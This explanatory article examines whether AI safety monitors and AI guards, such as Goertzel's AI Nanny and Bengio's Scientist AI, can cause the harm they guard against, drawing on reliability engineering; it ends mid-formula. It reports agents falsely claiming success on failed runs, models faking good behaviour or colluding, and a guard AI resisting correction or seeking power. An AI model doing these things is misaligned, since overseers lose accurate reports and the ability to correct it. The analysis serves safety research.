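# Can AI safety monitors and AI-based countermeasures avoid causing the harm they are meant to prevent?

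## What safety monitors and AI-based countermeasures are, and how a safeguard can do harm

A safety monitor is a component that watches another system, called the monitored system, and can warn people, block actions or shut it down when it detects danger. Most monitors are simple and old, like smoke alarms or the switch that turns off a boiler's burner when the pressure gets too high. AI developers now put monitors on AI systems as well, and some of those monitors are themselves AI systems. A few proposals would use an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to guard against dangerous AI. All of these safeguards can fail, and some can fail in ways that cause the harm they are meant to prevent.

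### What a monitor does

A switch in the boiler senses the steam pressure and cuts the burner above a set limit. The European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) counts such switches among "safety accessories", devices that keep pressure equipment within its allowable limits. Some of them provide for "shutdown and lockout", meaning the burner stays off until somebody resets it. A guideline on the directive from the French standards body UNM (2022) gives a similar example, which consists of a low-water gauge, the burner shutdown and all the safety logic between them. The monitor is that whole chain, and a fault anywhere in it can disable the protection.

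Engineers in the process industries have separate names for the three things a monitor can do. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for sites with major hazards, distinguishes alarms, interlocks and trips. An alarm warns an operator. An interlock blocks an action that might start an accident, for example by holding a pressure vessel's door closed while the contents are still dangerous. A trip, such as the pressure cut-out, detects that the plant has left its safe limits and brings it back to a safe state, often by shutting it down.

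Warning makes a person part of the safety system, even though it sounds like the mildest of the three. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, and it does not assume a rate lower than one in a hundred. Each figure is a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed.

### The range of AI safeguards

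An overseer AI is an AI system that monitors, judges or supervises another AI system. "AI-based countermeasure" is a wider term for any AI system that people build or deploy to prevent harm from other AI systems.

The narrower safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that sort text or images into categories. They screen users' requests and the model's answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though they use extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Other monitors read a model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before an answer) or its internal computations. When a monitor detects a risk, operators can log it, filter the content, flag the activity or shut the system down.

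Agents, AI systems that take actions through software, need a monitor that follows what they do because they don't reliably report their own failures. *CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate a computer through its screen. On OSWorld, a set of test tasks for such agents, the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of 71 failed runs. CURA can read the agent's behaviour but cannot alter it, and its signal can be used to bring in a person or stop the run.

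A pre-release safety test checks a system before it reaches the public. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Developers can also use AI to research how to make AI systems safe, which is called automated alignment research. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It might both speed up safety research and act as a guardrail on any agent. A more extreme safeguard is the "AI Nanny", a hypothetical general intelligence that would police all other AI. Because it would have the power to stop every other system, a fault in it would be a much larger problem than a fault in a request filter,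 which annoys users or lets a harmful request through.

### Misses and false interventions

A monitor misses when it fails to act on a real danger, and makes a false intervention when it acts although there is no danger. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats the human overseer's job as a signal detection task. It separates detection from intervention, which requires its own means and authority, because someone can spot a problem and have no way to stop it.

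Most monitors compute a score and act when it crosses a threshold. Lowering the threshold means fewer misses but more false interventions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a simulated monitor that replays recorded agent runs and raises an alarm at patterns such as looping. At a strict setting, it raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures. At a looser setting, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, so about one in seven was false. The paper recommends the strict setting for automatic action, such as resetting the agent, and the looser one for alerting a person. That seems sensible, although the strict monitor misses nearly nine in ten failures. Where real danger is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false interventions than true ones.

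False interventions are hard to count because when a monitor stops a robot and no accident follows, the stop may have prevented an accident or there may have been no danger. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, makes this point and calls for independent evidence of failure, or of its early signs, before anyone labels an alarm false.

### The routes to harm

Medicine has a word, iatrogenesis, for harm that comes from treatment. Safeguards have at least six routes to something similar.

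- Misspecification is a gap between what a system was told to do or detect and what its designers wanted. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, tells of a low-pressure alarm on a water supply for firefighting. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, the pressure trapped in the pipe stayed high, and the alarm stayed silent. It detected low pressure, as asked, when the designers wanted to know whether there was water.
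- A harmful false intervention does damage by acting when nothing was wrong. A boiler that cuts out for no reason on a freezing night can burst pipes or endanger a patient.
- Shared failure is the failure of two safeguards, or of a safeguard and the monitored system, from one cause or in the same situations. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, as Nuclear Engineering International recounts, the tsunami was a common cause that overwhelmed the layered defences, even though individual engineered systems held up well beyond what their designers had planned for.
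- Encouragement of greater risk happens when people feel protected and take more chances. The standard example, which *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites in a study of language models working in groups, is Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers respond to mandatory safety devices, such as seat belts, with riskier driving, which works against the protection that the devices give.
- Damage done while testing comes from the effort to find out whether a safeguard or a system is safe. HSE accepts that safety sometimes rules out testing a trip under the conditions of a real emergency, and warns that remote diagnostic equipment can itself set off unexpected operations.
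- Takeover or misuse turns a safeguard's powers to another purpose. Whoever controls a system that can block and shut down others, whether an intruder, its owner or the AI itself, holds those powers too.

These routes can combine. A single error in specifying a monitor that people trust may lead to a missed detection, a false sense of security and a larger accident.

### Defence in depth and the safety case

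Engineers rarely expect one safeguard to be perfect, so they usually combine several so that the system stays safe if some fail. This is called defence in depth. The glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists five levels for a nuclear plant. The first prevents departures from normal operation, the second detects and controls them, and the third protects the reactor core. The fourth deals with severe accidents, and the fifth with the consequences of a radioactive release. The IAEA treats the independence of the levels as a necessary part of defence in depth. AI developers have adopted a version of this approach that combines a safety-trained model, filters on its inputs and outputs, and further monitors on the content.

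Dung and Mai show with a small calculation how much hangs on independence. One technique that fails with probability 0.01 gives an overall failure probability of 0.01. Take instead ten much worse techniques, each of which fails with probability 0.1 and each sufficient on its own. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001.

If the ten always fail together, the chance that they all fail is 0.1, ten times worse than the single good technique. Real safeguards fall somewhere between. The two authors compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions are shared between techniques. They reasoned this through without running tests, and mostly considered training and design methods. They set monitoring aside, so separate evidence is needed on whether a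 monitor fails under the same conditions as the system it watches.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) raises a deeper objection to this kind of calculation. It draws on the study of industrial disasters to argue that safety is a property of whole systems, including people and organisations, and that accidents can happen even when every component works to its specification. Organisations multiply small failure probabilities, sometimes taking the manufacturer's word for them, and get a false sense of control. Allowing for shared failure corrects part of the calculation, but the result still leaves out accidents in which no component failed.

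A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the boiler, the top claim might be that it is safe enough to run unattended in a school basement. Smaller claims about the burner, the cut-out and the inspection schedule would support it, each with its own evidence. The stated use matters because evidence that the boiler is safe in a basement may do little to show that it is safe on a ship.

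A safety argument that relies on a monitor must also cover the monitor itself. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on AI that controls physical machines, lists what designers should specify for each monitored condition: the assumption at stake, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the required response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the event. They should also specify what happens when the monitor fails, whether from gaps in coverage, stale data, wrong thresholds, an interrupted service or too many alerts to handle.

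### Harmless or net-beneficial

People often confuse whether a safeguard can be free of all such harm with whether it prevents more harm than it causes.

A safeguard that can act on the world almost certainly cannot avoid causing some harm. A monitor that never acts makes no false interventions, but it is useless. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots that run on AI models, five of eight pairings of monitor and response ended up with thresholds that raised no alarms on fresh data.

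The second question requires a comparison, which good detection scores do not provide. The monitors in *RESCUE* met conventional criteria for detection and timing in 61 of 75 verdicts. Yet on the main test conditions, where the robot was already competent, there was no evidence that any family of monitors had a lower cost than never intervening. When the same alarm triggered a scripted recovery instead of an immediate stop and reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of between 3.1 and 13.4, but the monitors were still not worth having overall. These results come from robot tasks in a test setting, and they could easily be different for a monitor that guards against rarer and worse accidents.

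Safety engineers mostly work on the second question. HSE asks whether safeguards together reduce risk to a tolerable level, not to zero. The same question applies to seat-belt laws. If riskier driving offsets only part of the belts' protection, the law is still worth having, but if it offsets all of it, the law has no net benefit. Even when a safeguard reduces harm on average, the people it harms may not be the people it protects, and a safeguard that helps a thousand times and then causes one irreversible disaster may do more harm than good. The first question therefore still matters to some extent for the most powerful countermeasures, where a single failure could be that severe.

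### What the evidence can show

Arguments and formal models can show that a harm is possible and under what conditions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, the maker of a general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it. In this game, weak safety rules that bind only the specialists can backfire, while suitable rules for both the maker and the specialists improve safety and performance. The model doesn't show whether real companies behave like its players. Similarly, probability theory gives the exact consequences of given error rates, but someone has to measure those rates separately.

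Safety engineering draws on careful investigations of real accidents. One British analysis of why control systems fail, HSE's *Out of control* (2003), uses the same incidents as its 1995 edition. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause in 44% of the 34 incidents. This figure shows how common that cause was among failures, but not how likely any particular system is to fail, because the sample excludes systems that worked. Unlike boilers, AI safeguards also face people who try to get past them, and Bengio and colleagues report that these people still succeed at a high rate.

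In experiments on overseer AIs, researchers can plant a known danger and count how often the overseer catches it. *CURA*, for instance, detected 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended, with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. Such results may not hold in real use, and this doubt has grown because models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment.

Figures from monitors in use avoid that doubt, but they leave out misses that nobody noticed. A low count of harms can also reflect a barrier that blocks violations rather than a system that rarely attempts them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that under one kind of stress the language model Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82%, but violations took effect at a rate of only 41%, so outcome figures alone would have missed half the attempts. Developers also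 vary widely in how much they publish about their safeguards.

One good incident report is enough to prove that harm can occur in a particular way, but it cannot show how often it does. Accidents that a safeguard prevented are seldom reported.

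## The case for and against a powerful AI that guards against other AI

Nobody has built a general intelligence that polices other AI systems, so the evidence on this safeguard consists of arguments. Many start from *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) by Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence. He proposed a guard that would restrain dangerous technology while people worked out what they wanted from it, and he published a journal article on the same idea in 2012.

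### The AI Nanny

Goertzel worried about the Singularity, a hypothetical time when machines far more intelligent than people transform the world faster than anyone can follow. He thought that it could turn out wonderfully or kill everyone and that nobody knew how to make it go well, so the Nanny would delay it.

The Nanny would be more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. It would have access to surveillance systems worldwide, control a huge force of robots, and connect to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. It would choose its actions by calculating which ones best served an explicit set of goals.

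Goertzel lists seven goals to program into the Nanny in advance. It should strongly resist changing its own goals and resist any rapid change to its own intelligence. It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand. It should help end disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of useful goods, and it should prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals. It should stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its goals. Within 200 years, it should hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. The goal of preventing threatening technologies depends on all the others, so a mistake in any goal would also change which technologies the Nanny suppresses.

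The argument for building it has five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to create than a technology that would predictably bring about a good Singularity.
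5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel considers the first four premises likely but not certain, and the fifth a value judgement. He concludes that trying to build a Nanny is probably a good idea. He accepts that installing one would require either a single party acting without everyone else's permission or more cooperation between governments than exists today. The second option is slightly at odds with the first premise, because governments that could agree to install a Nanny might also be able to agree to slow down technology without one.

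The fourth premise matters most, because if a Nanny is as hard to build as the self-improving AI it is meant to delay, building one gains no time. Goertzel argues briefly that keeping an AI's goals fixed while it repeatedly redesigns itself raises deep philosophical and technical problems, whereas building a Nanny is merely a very difficult engineering project that might take a couple of decades.

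He answers many objections, some better than others. When critics ask why the Nanny wouldn't drop its goals and become a dictator, he replies that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. That seems right, but a system can do great harm without changing its goals.

AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this argument is mainly evolutionary and applies to an AI competing with rivals of similar strength, and that the Nanny would have no such rivals. His reply does not address the version of the argument in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015). In that version, extra resources help with nearly any goal, and a system that survives can keep pursuing its goals, so an AI with no rivals has the same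 reasons to acquire resources and protect itself.

Goertzel concedes most of the objection about the Nanny's goals. If designers specify the goals imprecisely, the Nanny may interpret them in ways nobody intended, then resist correction because it was programmed to resist changes. He calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". His partial remedy is to give the Nanny the goal of staying open to the possibility that it has misread its goals, though he admits it could misread that goal too. He also suggests getting a feel for the system before giving it much power, and asks critics to compare it with the alternatives rather than with perfect safety.

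It is fair to ask for the comparison, but early testing is less reassuring, since a system that behaves well with few powers may behave differently once it controls the world's robots. Goertzel offers only "Oops" in response to another possibility he raises, that someone notices a fatal flaw just after the Nanny starts, when nobody can undo the mistake.

### The circularity objection

The problem with imprecise goals leads to an objection to the whole plan:

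1. The Nanny must be able to stop any other AI from taking control, so it needs enormous power.
2. A system with that much power, acting on its own judgement, needs goals precise enough that it stops dangerous AI without harming people.
3. Specifying such goals, and building a system that keeps to them, may be as hard as making any general AI safe.
4. If people can't do this, the Nanny is itself a dangerous AI. If they can, they could build a safe general AI directly.
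5. The Nanny therefore presupposes the solution that it was meant to buy time to find.

Sotala and Yampolskiy make the point about precise goals, but find it unclear how much easier the Nanny's goals would be to define than those of an AI with more freedom to act. They conclude that the idea has promise but may not work. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a "Friendly AI", meaning one whose goals reliably fit human values.

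The objection succeeds if a safe Nanny requires all of the solutions. If it requires only most of them, the Nanny could still give researchers time to find the rest, which might include the hardest part. For instance, Goertzel's design avoids rapid self-modification, so his engineers would not have to show that its goals survive hundreds of redesigns. The objection therefore depends on how difficult two unsolved problems are compared with each other, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

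There are still good reasons to expect trouble with the goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine told to satisfy human preferences, which might alter people's brains so that they want things that are easy to provide. The Nanny's rule about majority opposition also has gaps. The Nanny would have to predict what people would oppose, and the rule would permit it to harm a minority if most people didn't mind. Even its central task is vague, because a guard against dangerous general AI would need some way to recognise it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report, from Goertzel's own later work, that no clear line divides general AI from narrow AI, which is good at one sort of task, and that attempts to draw one have failed.

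Sotala and Yampolskiy find a similar circular problem in proposals to control AI through laws and markets. Some AI systems may never adopt cooperative values, so the laws would need strong enforcement. Once AI systems hold great power, humans and narrow AI could not enforce the laws alone, so society would need general AI systems that already conform to human values. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that working on safe AI first is better. This argument is weaker for the period before AI systems become that powerful, when people with good tools might still be able to enforce the laws.

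### Godzilla and the limits of monitoring

Even a guard with well-specified goals could fail. In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth compares using one AI to control another with asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argues that something will go wrong that the designers did not foresee, and that nobody will be able to recover from it. People use an AI overseer because they can't notice the relevant problems themselves, so nobody will catch the problems it misses. He applies the same reasoning to an AI that helps design its successor, since anyone with a better test for the successor would already have tried it on the first AI.

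Wentworth also tells readers that such plans will obviously fail, even if they can't explain why. This is a weak argument against any particular design. Commenters on the essay pointed out that modern computers depend on unreliable parts that check one another. For example, memory chips correct their own errors, and small watchdog circuits restart a frozen processor.

In reply, Wentworth narrowed his claim, saying he mostly objects to plans that rely mainly on one AI to save people from another. He thinks a plan with an AI guard might have a decent chance if researchers had very good tools for understanding what happens inside an AI, but that the tools would provide nearly all of the safety.

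Another commenter asked whether Godzilla fighting Mega-Godzilla was at least better than Mega-Godzilla alone. Wentworth replied that the proper comparison is with a realistic world in which the clever scheme has failed. Someone else answered that the comparison should be with the average over all outcomes, including those where the guard works. The average seems to be the right measure, though by that measure a guard that can itself do damage can still be worse than no guard.

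A more optimistic view is that a guard AI need not add a second threat. The same total computing power could run one large AI or two competing ones, and weaker parties, such as voters and customers, usually do better when stronger ones compete for their support. Wentworth doubts that humans would have enough to offer once AI passes the human level. The optimistic view also requires the two AIs to remain rivals, and Sotala and Yampolskiy think it plausible that AI systems of similar design could coordinate better than people can.

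Roman Yampolskiy later argued more broadly, in *On monitorability of AI* (2024), that nobody can reliably predict some of advanced AI's capabilities before they appear. If so, the Nanny might fail to recognise a dangerous rival in time. Goertzel's answer to this kind of worry is that the Nanny would supervise human projects as a clever person might supervise a room full of chimps, but that doesn't help much if a project produces an AI cleverer than the Nanny. Yampolskiy's claim is less of a problem for a monitor that blocks a forbidden action when an AI attempts it, because that monitor doesn't have to predict the AI's future capabilities.

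### Guards with less to do

The circularity objection applies to a guard that acts freely in the world, and a narrower guard might not need the full range of human values. One commenter on Wentworth's essay proposed an overseer whose only possible output is a signal that shuts down the AI it watches, so people would not have to trust it with anything else. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a similar proposal by Carl Shulman for AI inspectors of international treaties. An inspector could have unlimited access to a state's secrets if it could communicate only information about violations.

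The commenter disputed that the guard needs wide powers, but someone must still define what should trigger the shutdown signal. A shutdown can also be dangerous, for example if the monitored system is running a power grid. The commenter argued that an overseer that fails to act leaves people no worse off than having no overseer, apart from its cost and any false confidence it creates. That may be true when the overseer misses a real danger, but it leaves out the harm the overseer could do by intervening when there is no danger. The commenter also warned that training the monitored AI after each shutdown might teach it to avoid detection. And a shutdown switch works only on the systems people have connected to it, whereas the Nanny was supposed to stop dangerous AI wherever anyone built it.

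Another response is that guarding is easier than building something safe. Planning a short delivery route that visits a thousand addresses takes skill, but confirming that a given route visits them all takes very little. A commenter with a background in systems engineering described the same practice in safety work, where a complicated program computes a plan and a much simpler one tests it against plain requirements. An AI guard that worked this way could be far less capable than the system it watched.

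The simple checker works because engineers can write down what they want from the plan. Nobody has a comparable list of requirements for a plan that must not hurt anyone. The checker might have to predict the plan's consequences, which could be as hard as making the plan. An AI with harmful goals could also search for plans that meet every written requirement but are still dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who supports AI guards, seems to accept part of this. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he thinks it "really important" that a guardrail AI be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If he is right, checking loses much of its advantage. Experiments can partly answer how well weaker judges can oversee stronger systems.

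Alexey Turchin thinks the guard need not be a general intelligence. His *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018) proposes "AI police", a worldwide surveillance system that uses narrow AI to find and stop people who might build an unauthorised general AI. Turchin wanted the simplest and safest system that could do the same job as Goertzel's Nanny, which would be hard to control because of its intelligence.

The AI police would keep the Nanny's global reach, but if Sotala and Yampolskiy are right that narrow AI cannot restrain powerful general AI, the police would have to catch every dangerous project before it finishes. A single miss could be enough to defeat them. They would also need a workable definition of dangerous AI, and surveillance on a scale that Sotala and Yampolskiy consider ethically problematic and politically unlikely. Sotala and Yampolskiy see some hope for a milder version, because less elaborate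 surveillance might detect the large investments that advanced research tends to need. Whoever ran the system could also abuse it.

### A guard without goals

Bengio aims to remove the guard's goals rather than perfect them. His Scientist AI would be built around a Predictor, a model that only estimates probabilities. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate the likely consequences, and a guardrail would block the action if the risk of harm was above a threshold. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also proposes using Scientist AI during an agent's training to create stress tests and flag dangerous edge cases.

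A system called a predictor may still have goals. Current AI systems learn by imitating human text and then by being rewarded for answers that users approve of. LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio develops Scientist AI, argues that both stages can produce goals their designers did not intend. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes two changes to the training.

The first is to separate the fact that somebody made a claim from the claim itself. If a website has a statement that a drug is safe, the Predictor should try to explain why the statement is there, without assuming it is true. It could then learn from human writing without absorbing human biases and drives.

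The second change is called consequence invariance. Training rewards the Predictor for how well its hypotheses explain the data, and never for what its answers cause in the world. A forecaster who earns a bonus whenever a prediction comes true might cause a bank run by predicting one, and then collect the bonus. With consequence invariance, the Predictor has no such incentive to influence events.

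*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in June 2026 by a team led by Bengio, presents a formal argument for this design. The Predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after taking the evidence into account. In rough outline, a Predictor could let serious harm past the guardrail only by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Such patterns are rare among the possible starting points of training, and training does not directly encourage them. Under these and other assumptions, the paper proves that training has only a small probability of producing a Predictor whose use with the guardrail carries more than a set level of harm.

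If the assumptions hold, this is a good answer to the circularity objection, because designers would not have to give the guard a complete set of human values. But the assumption that dangerous Predictors are rare needs support from outside the proof. Sotala and Yampolskiy point to cryptography, where attackers have broken implementations of communication protocols that researchers had proved secure. The proofs were correct, but some of their assumptions did not hold in practice.

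The specification problem also remains, though it is smaller, since someone must tell the guardrail what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. One version of the design would reject an action if it might violate any plausible reading of the safety rules. This would probably block more harmless actions, especially where the rules are vague.

The guarantee is also limited to goals and deception that arise within the Predictor, and the 2026 paper acknowledges that people could still use the Predictor as part of an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* leaves open whether the guardrail could guarantee absolute safety, especially if the monitored agent hides its goals. It suggests that stronger guarantees would require constraints on how developers build the agent. That brings back some of the original problem, because the guard would then work best with agents that were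 already fairly safe.

Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" people could build AI without hidden goals. For now, according to The Logic, LawZero has in mind a modest product, a guardrail tool that could attach to existing models. *AI Safety* likewise treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. The guardrail tool could be useful, but it would fall far short of the Nanny's role because it would not stop a developer who chose to leave it out.

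### Layers of imperfect guards

Another answer to the circularity objection is defence in depth, which uses many safeguards so that no single guard's goals have to be precise enough to trust on their own. A commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* imagined hundreds or thousands of safeguards, each of which might work in only a small fraction of cases. One safeguard could look inside an AI for parts that work out how to find security holes, and another could watch for unusual use of computing power. Earlier AI systems might help to build these safeguards.

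Wentworth replied that engineers can prove how many errors a data storage code will detect and correct, but there is no equivalent theory for AI. He also expects failures to be highly correlated. A system's way of thinking may change as it becomes more capable, and a whole set of monitors trained on the old way could then fail at the same time, a shared failure like the one in Dung and Mai's calculation.

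Another commenter pointed out that an AI with harmful goals could look for exactly the combination of failures that engineers had dismissed as too unlikely, whereas storage drives mostly fail at random. This makes the problem closer to computer security than to ordinary reliability engineering. Someone else replied that security is difficult but not hopeless, and that partial successes count. Layers of safeguards can therefore help, provided that a hostile AI cannot defeat them all in the same way and that adding a layer does not create new ways to fail.

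The circularity objection applies most strongly to the guard that Goertzel described, which has wide powers and a mandate to use them on its own judgement. Most of the replies avoid the objection by giving the guard less to do, and so give up protection against AI that other people build elsewhere. Turchin's police would keep that protection but would require worldwide surveillance.

Even the smaller guards need to be checked. In May 2026 more than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. The resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus supports research on non-agentic guardrails such as Scientist AI. It also identifies a core gap in work on scalable oversight, which is that no one has verified whether the overseer AIs are themselves aligned, meaning that they behave as their designers intend. The gap is becoming more serious because AI companies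 increasingly use AI in their own research, including to oversee safety.

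## How much safety a fallible monitor adds, and when it subtracts

As Dung and Mai's calculation showed, ten weak safeguards protect much better than one good one if they fail independently, but worse if they always fail together. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" for AI, but layers that look different can have the same weaknesses. The safety a monitor adds depends on how much its failures overlap with those of the system it watches, and on how much damage it does when it intervenes unnecessarily.

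### Shared weaknesses

Three of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai compared are cheap and fit easily into the way developers already train AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and a second technique uses ratings from an AI instead. In the third, weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

All three may fail under the same five of the seven conditions:

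- AI abilities become very great or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- A model applies its safety training to new situations in dangerous ways.

Collusion between AI systems could also defeat the two techniques that use AI supervisors. The seventh condition is that developers won't pay for safety. This is less of a problem for cheap techniques but a serious one for Scientist AI and iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.

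The most promising pair was debate and representation engineering. In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that fakes good behaviour. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Representation engineering might miss a model that starts deceiving early, but it still works under four conditions that may make debate fail. Every technique on the list except Scientist AI, including these two, may fail if safety training carries over badly to new situations.

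Some of Dung and Mai's judgements are shaky. In their summary table, they mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The table's entries are only "yes", "no" or "unclear", so they can't be used to calculate how likely two techniques are to fail together. If two techniques share a failure condition, that means only that both might fail under it. Each could fail in a fifth of the cases where the condition holds, but in different cases.

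### Why two averages are not enough

Calculating the joint failure probability requires knowing how the two chances of failure vary from case to case. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the standard formula for two pieces of software that back each other up. Let A be the monitored system and B the monitor. If pA is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen case, and pB is the probability that B misses the danger, then

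probability that both fail = pA × pB + Cov(A, B).

Cov(A, B) is the covariance between a case's difficulty for the system and its difficulty for the monitor. Difficulty for the system means the chance that a system of that kind fails on the case. The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and zero if the two difficulties are unrelated. It is negative if the monitor is strongest where the system is weakest, which is what a designer would want.

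Suppose that 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard, and that within each group the two fail independently.

| Cases | Share | System fails | Monitor misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| All cases | 100% | 0.0109 | 0.059 | 0.0050 |

Multiplying the two averages, 0.0109 and 0.059, gives about 0.00064. The true joint rate is about 0.0050, nearly eight times as high. The difference, about 0.0044, is the covariance.

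This monitor catches only 54% of the failures that actually happen, because about 92% of them come from the hard cases, where it does badly. That cuts the failure rate by slightly more than half, which is well worth having if the monitor does no other harm. A tester who drew cases at random would overestimate the benefit, because they would find that the monitor catches 94% of dangers and expect a seventeenfold cut.

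Lowering the monitor's overall miss rate may not help either. If engineers eliminated all its misses on easy cases, the overall miss rate would fall from 5.9% to 5%, but the joint failure rate would hardly change. If they instead reduced its miss rate on hard cases from 50% to 40%, the overall miss rate would fall to 4.9%, almost the same improvement, but joint failures would drop by a fifth.

Failures usually seem to have positive covariance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Something similar seems to happen with AI judges. In Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), two judges together missed 5.2% of dangerous agent actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. One of those judges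 paired with a rule-based filter missed 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%.

Yang also saw the problem with average scores. An extra set of rules cut the filter's miss rate by 20% but caught none of the dangerous actions that panels of three AI judges had let through. The filter helped because it worked differently from the judges, but it still missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area that its standard rules did not cover. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the safeguards.

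### Monitors that might be perfect

Covariance is very hard to estimate before a system goes into use. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid estimating it when the monitor is extremely simple. Their work grew out of assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Its probability of failure on demand had to be no higher than 10⁻³. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

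They call such a backup "possibly perfect". Perfect here means only that the design will never cause a critical failure, however long the backup is in use. Let q be the probability that the backup is not perfect. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. If the main system works, there is no accident. If the backup is perfect, there is also no accident. An accident therefore requires the main system to fail and the backup to be imperfect.
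2. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does.
3. Whether the backup has a fault was settled when engineers built it. Learning that it has one doesn't change the chance that the main system fails on this particular occasion.
4. The probability that both fail is therefore at most pA × q.

If the main system fails with probability pA = 10⁻³ and the backup is imperfect with probability q = 10⁻², the probability that both fail is at most 10⁻⁵. The covariance disappears because the backup's imperfection doesn't vary from case to case, so it can't be correlated with how difficult a case is. The bound is cautious because an imperfect backup would probably still work on some of the occasions when the main system fails.

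In practice, nobody knows pA or q exactly, and the same misunderstanding of what the plant needs could spoil both systems. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some common cause defeats both:

probability that both fail ≤ C + (1 − C) × pA × q.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which brings the total in the example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the components soon stops helping, because C remains. If pA and q were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered safeguards on generative AI, describes the same limit. Layers that share training data or underlying models can fail together from a common cause, and adding more layers cannot guarantee a miss rate below the probability of that cause.

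### When the monitor acts for no reason

A reactor has a safe state, so an unnecessary shutdown is usually just expensive. An aircraft in flight can't simply stop. Littlewood and Rushby extended their analysis to designs for aircraft in which a complex system does the work and a simple monitor raises an alarm when it detects a failure. The alarm makes other systems ignore the failed one. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

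risk per hour ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × q₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + G × q₂).

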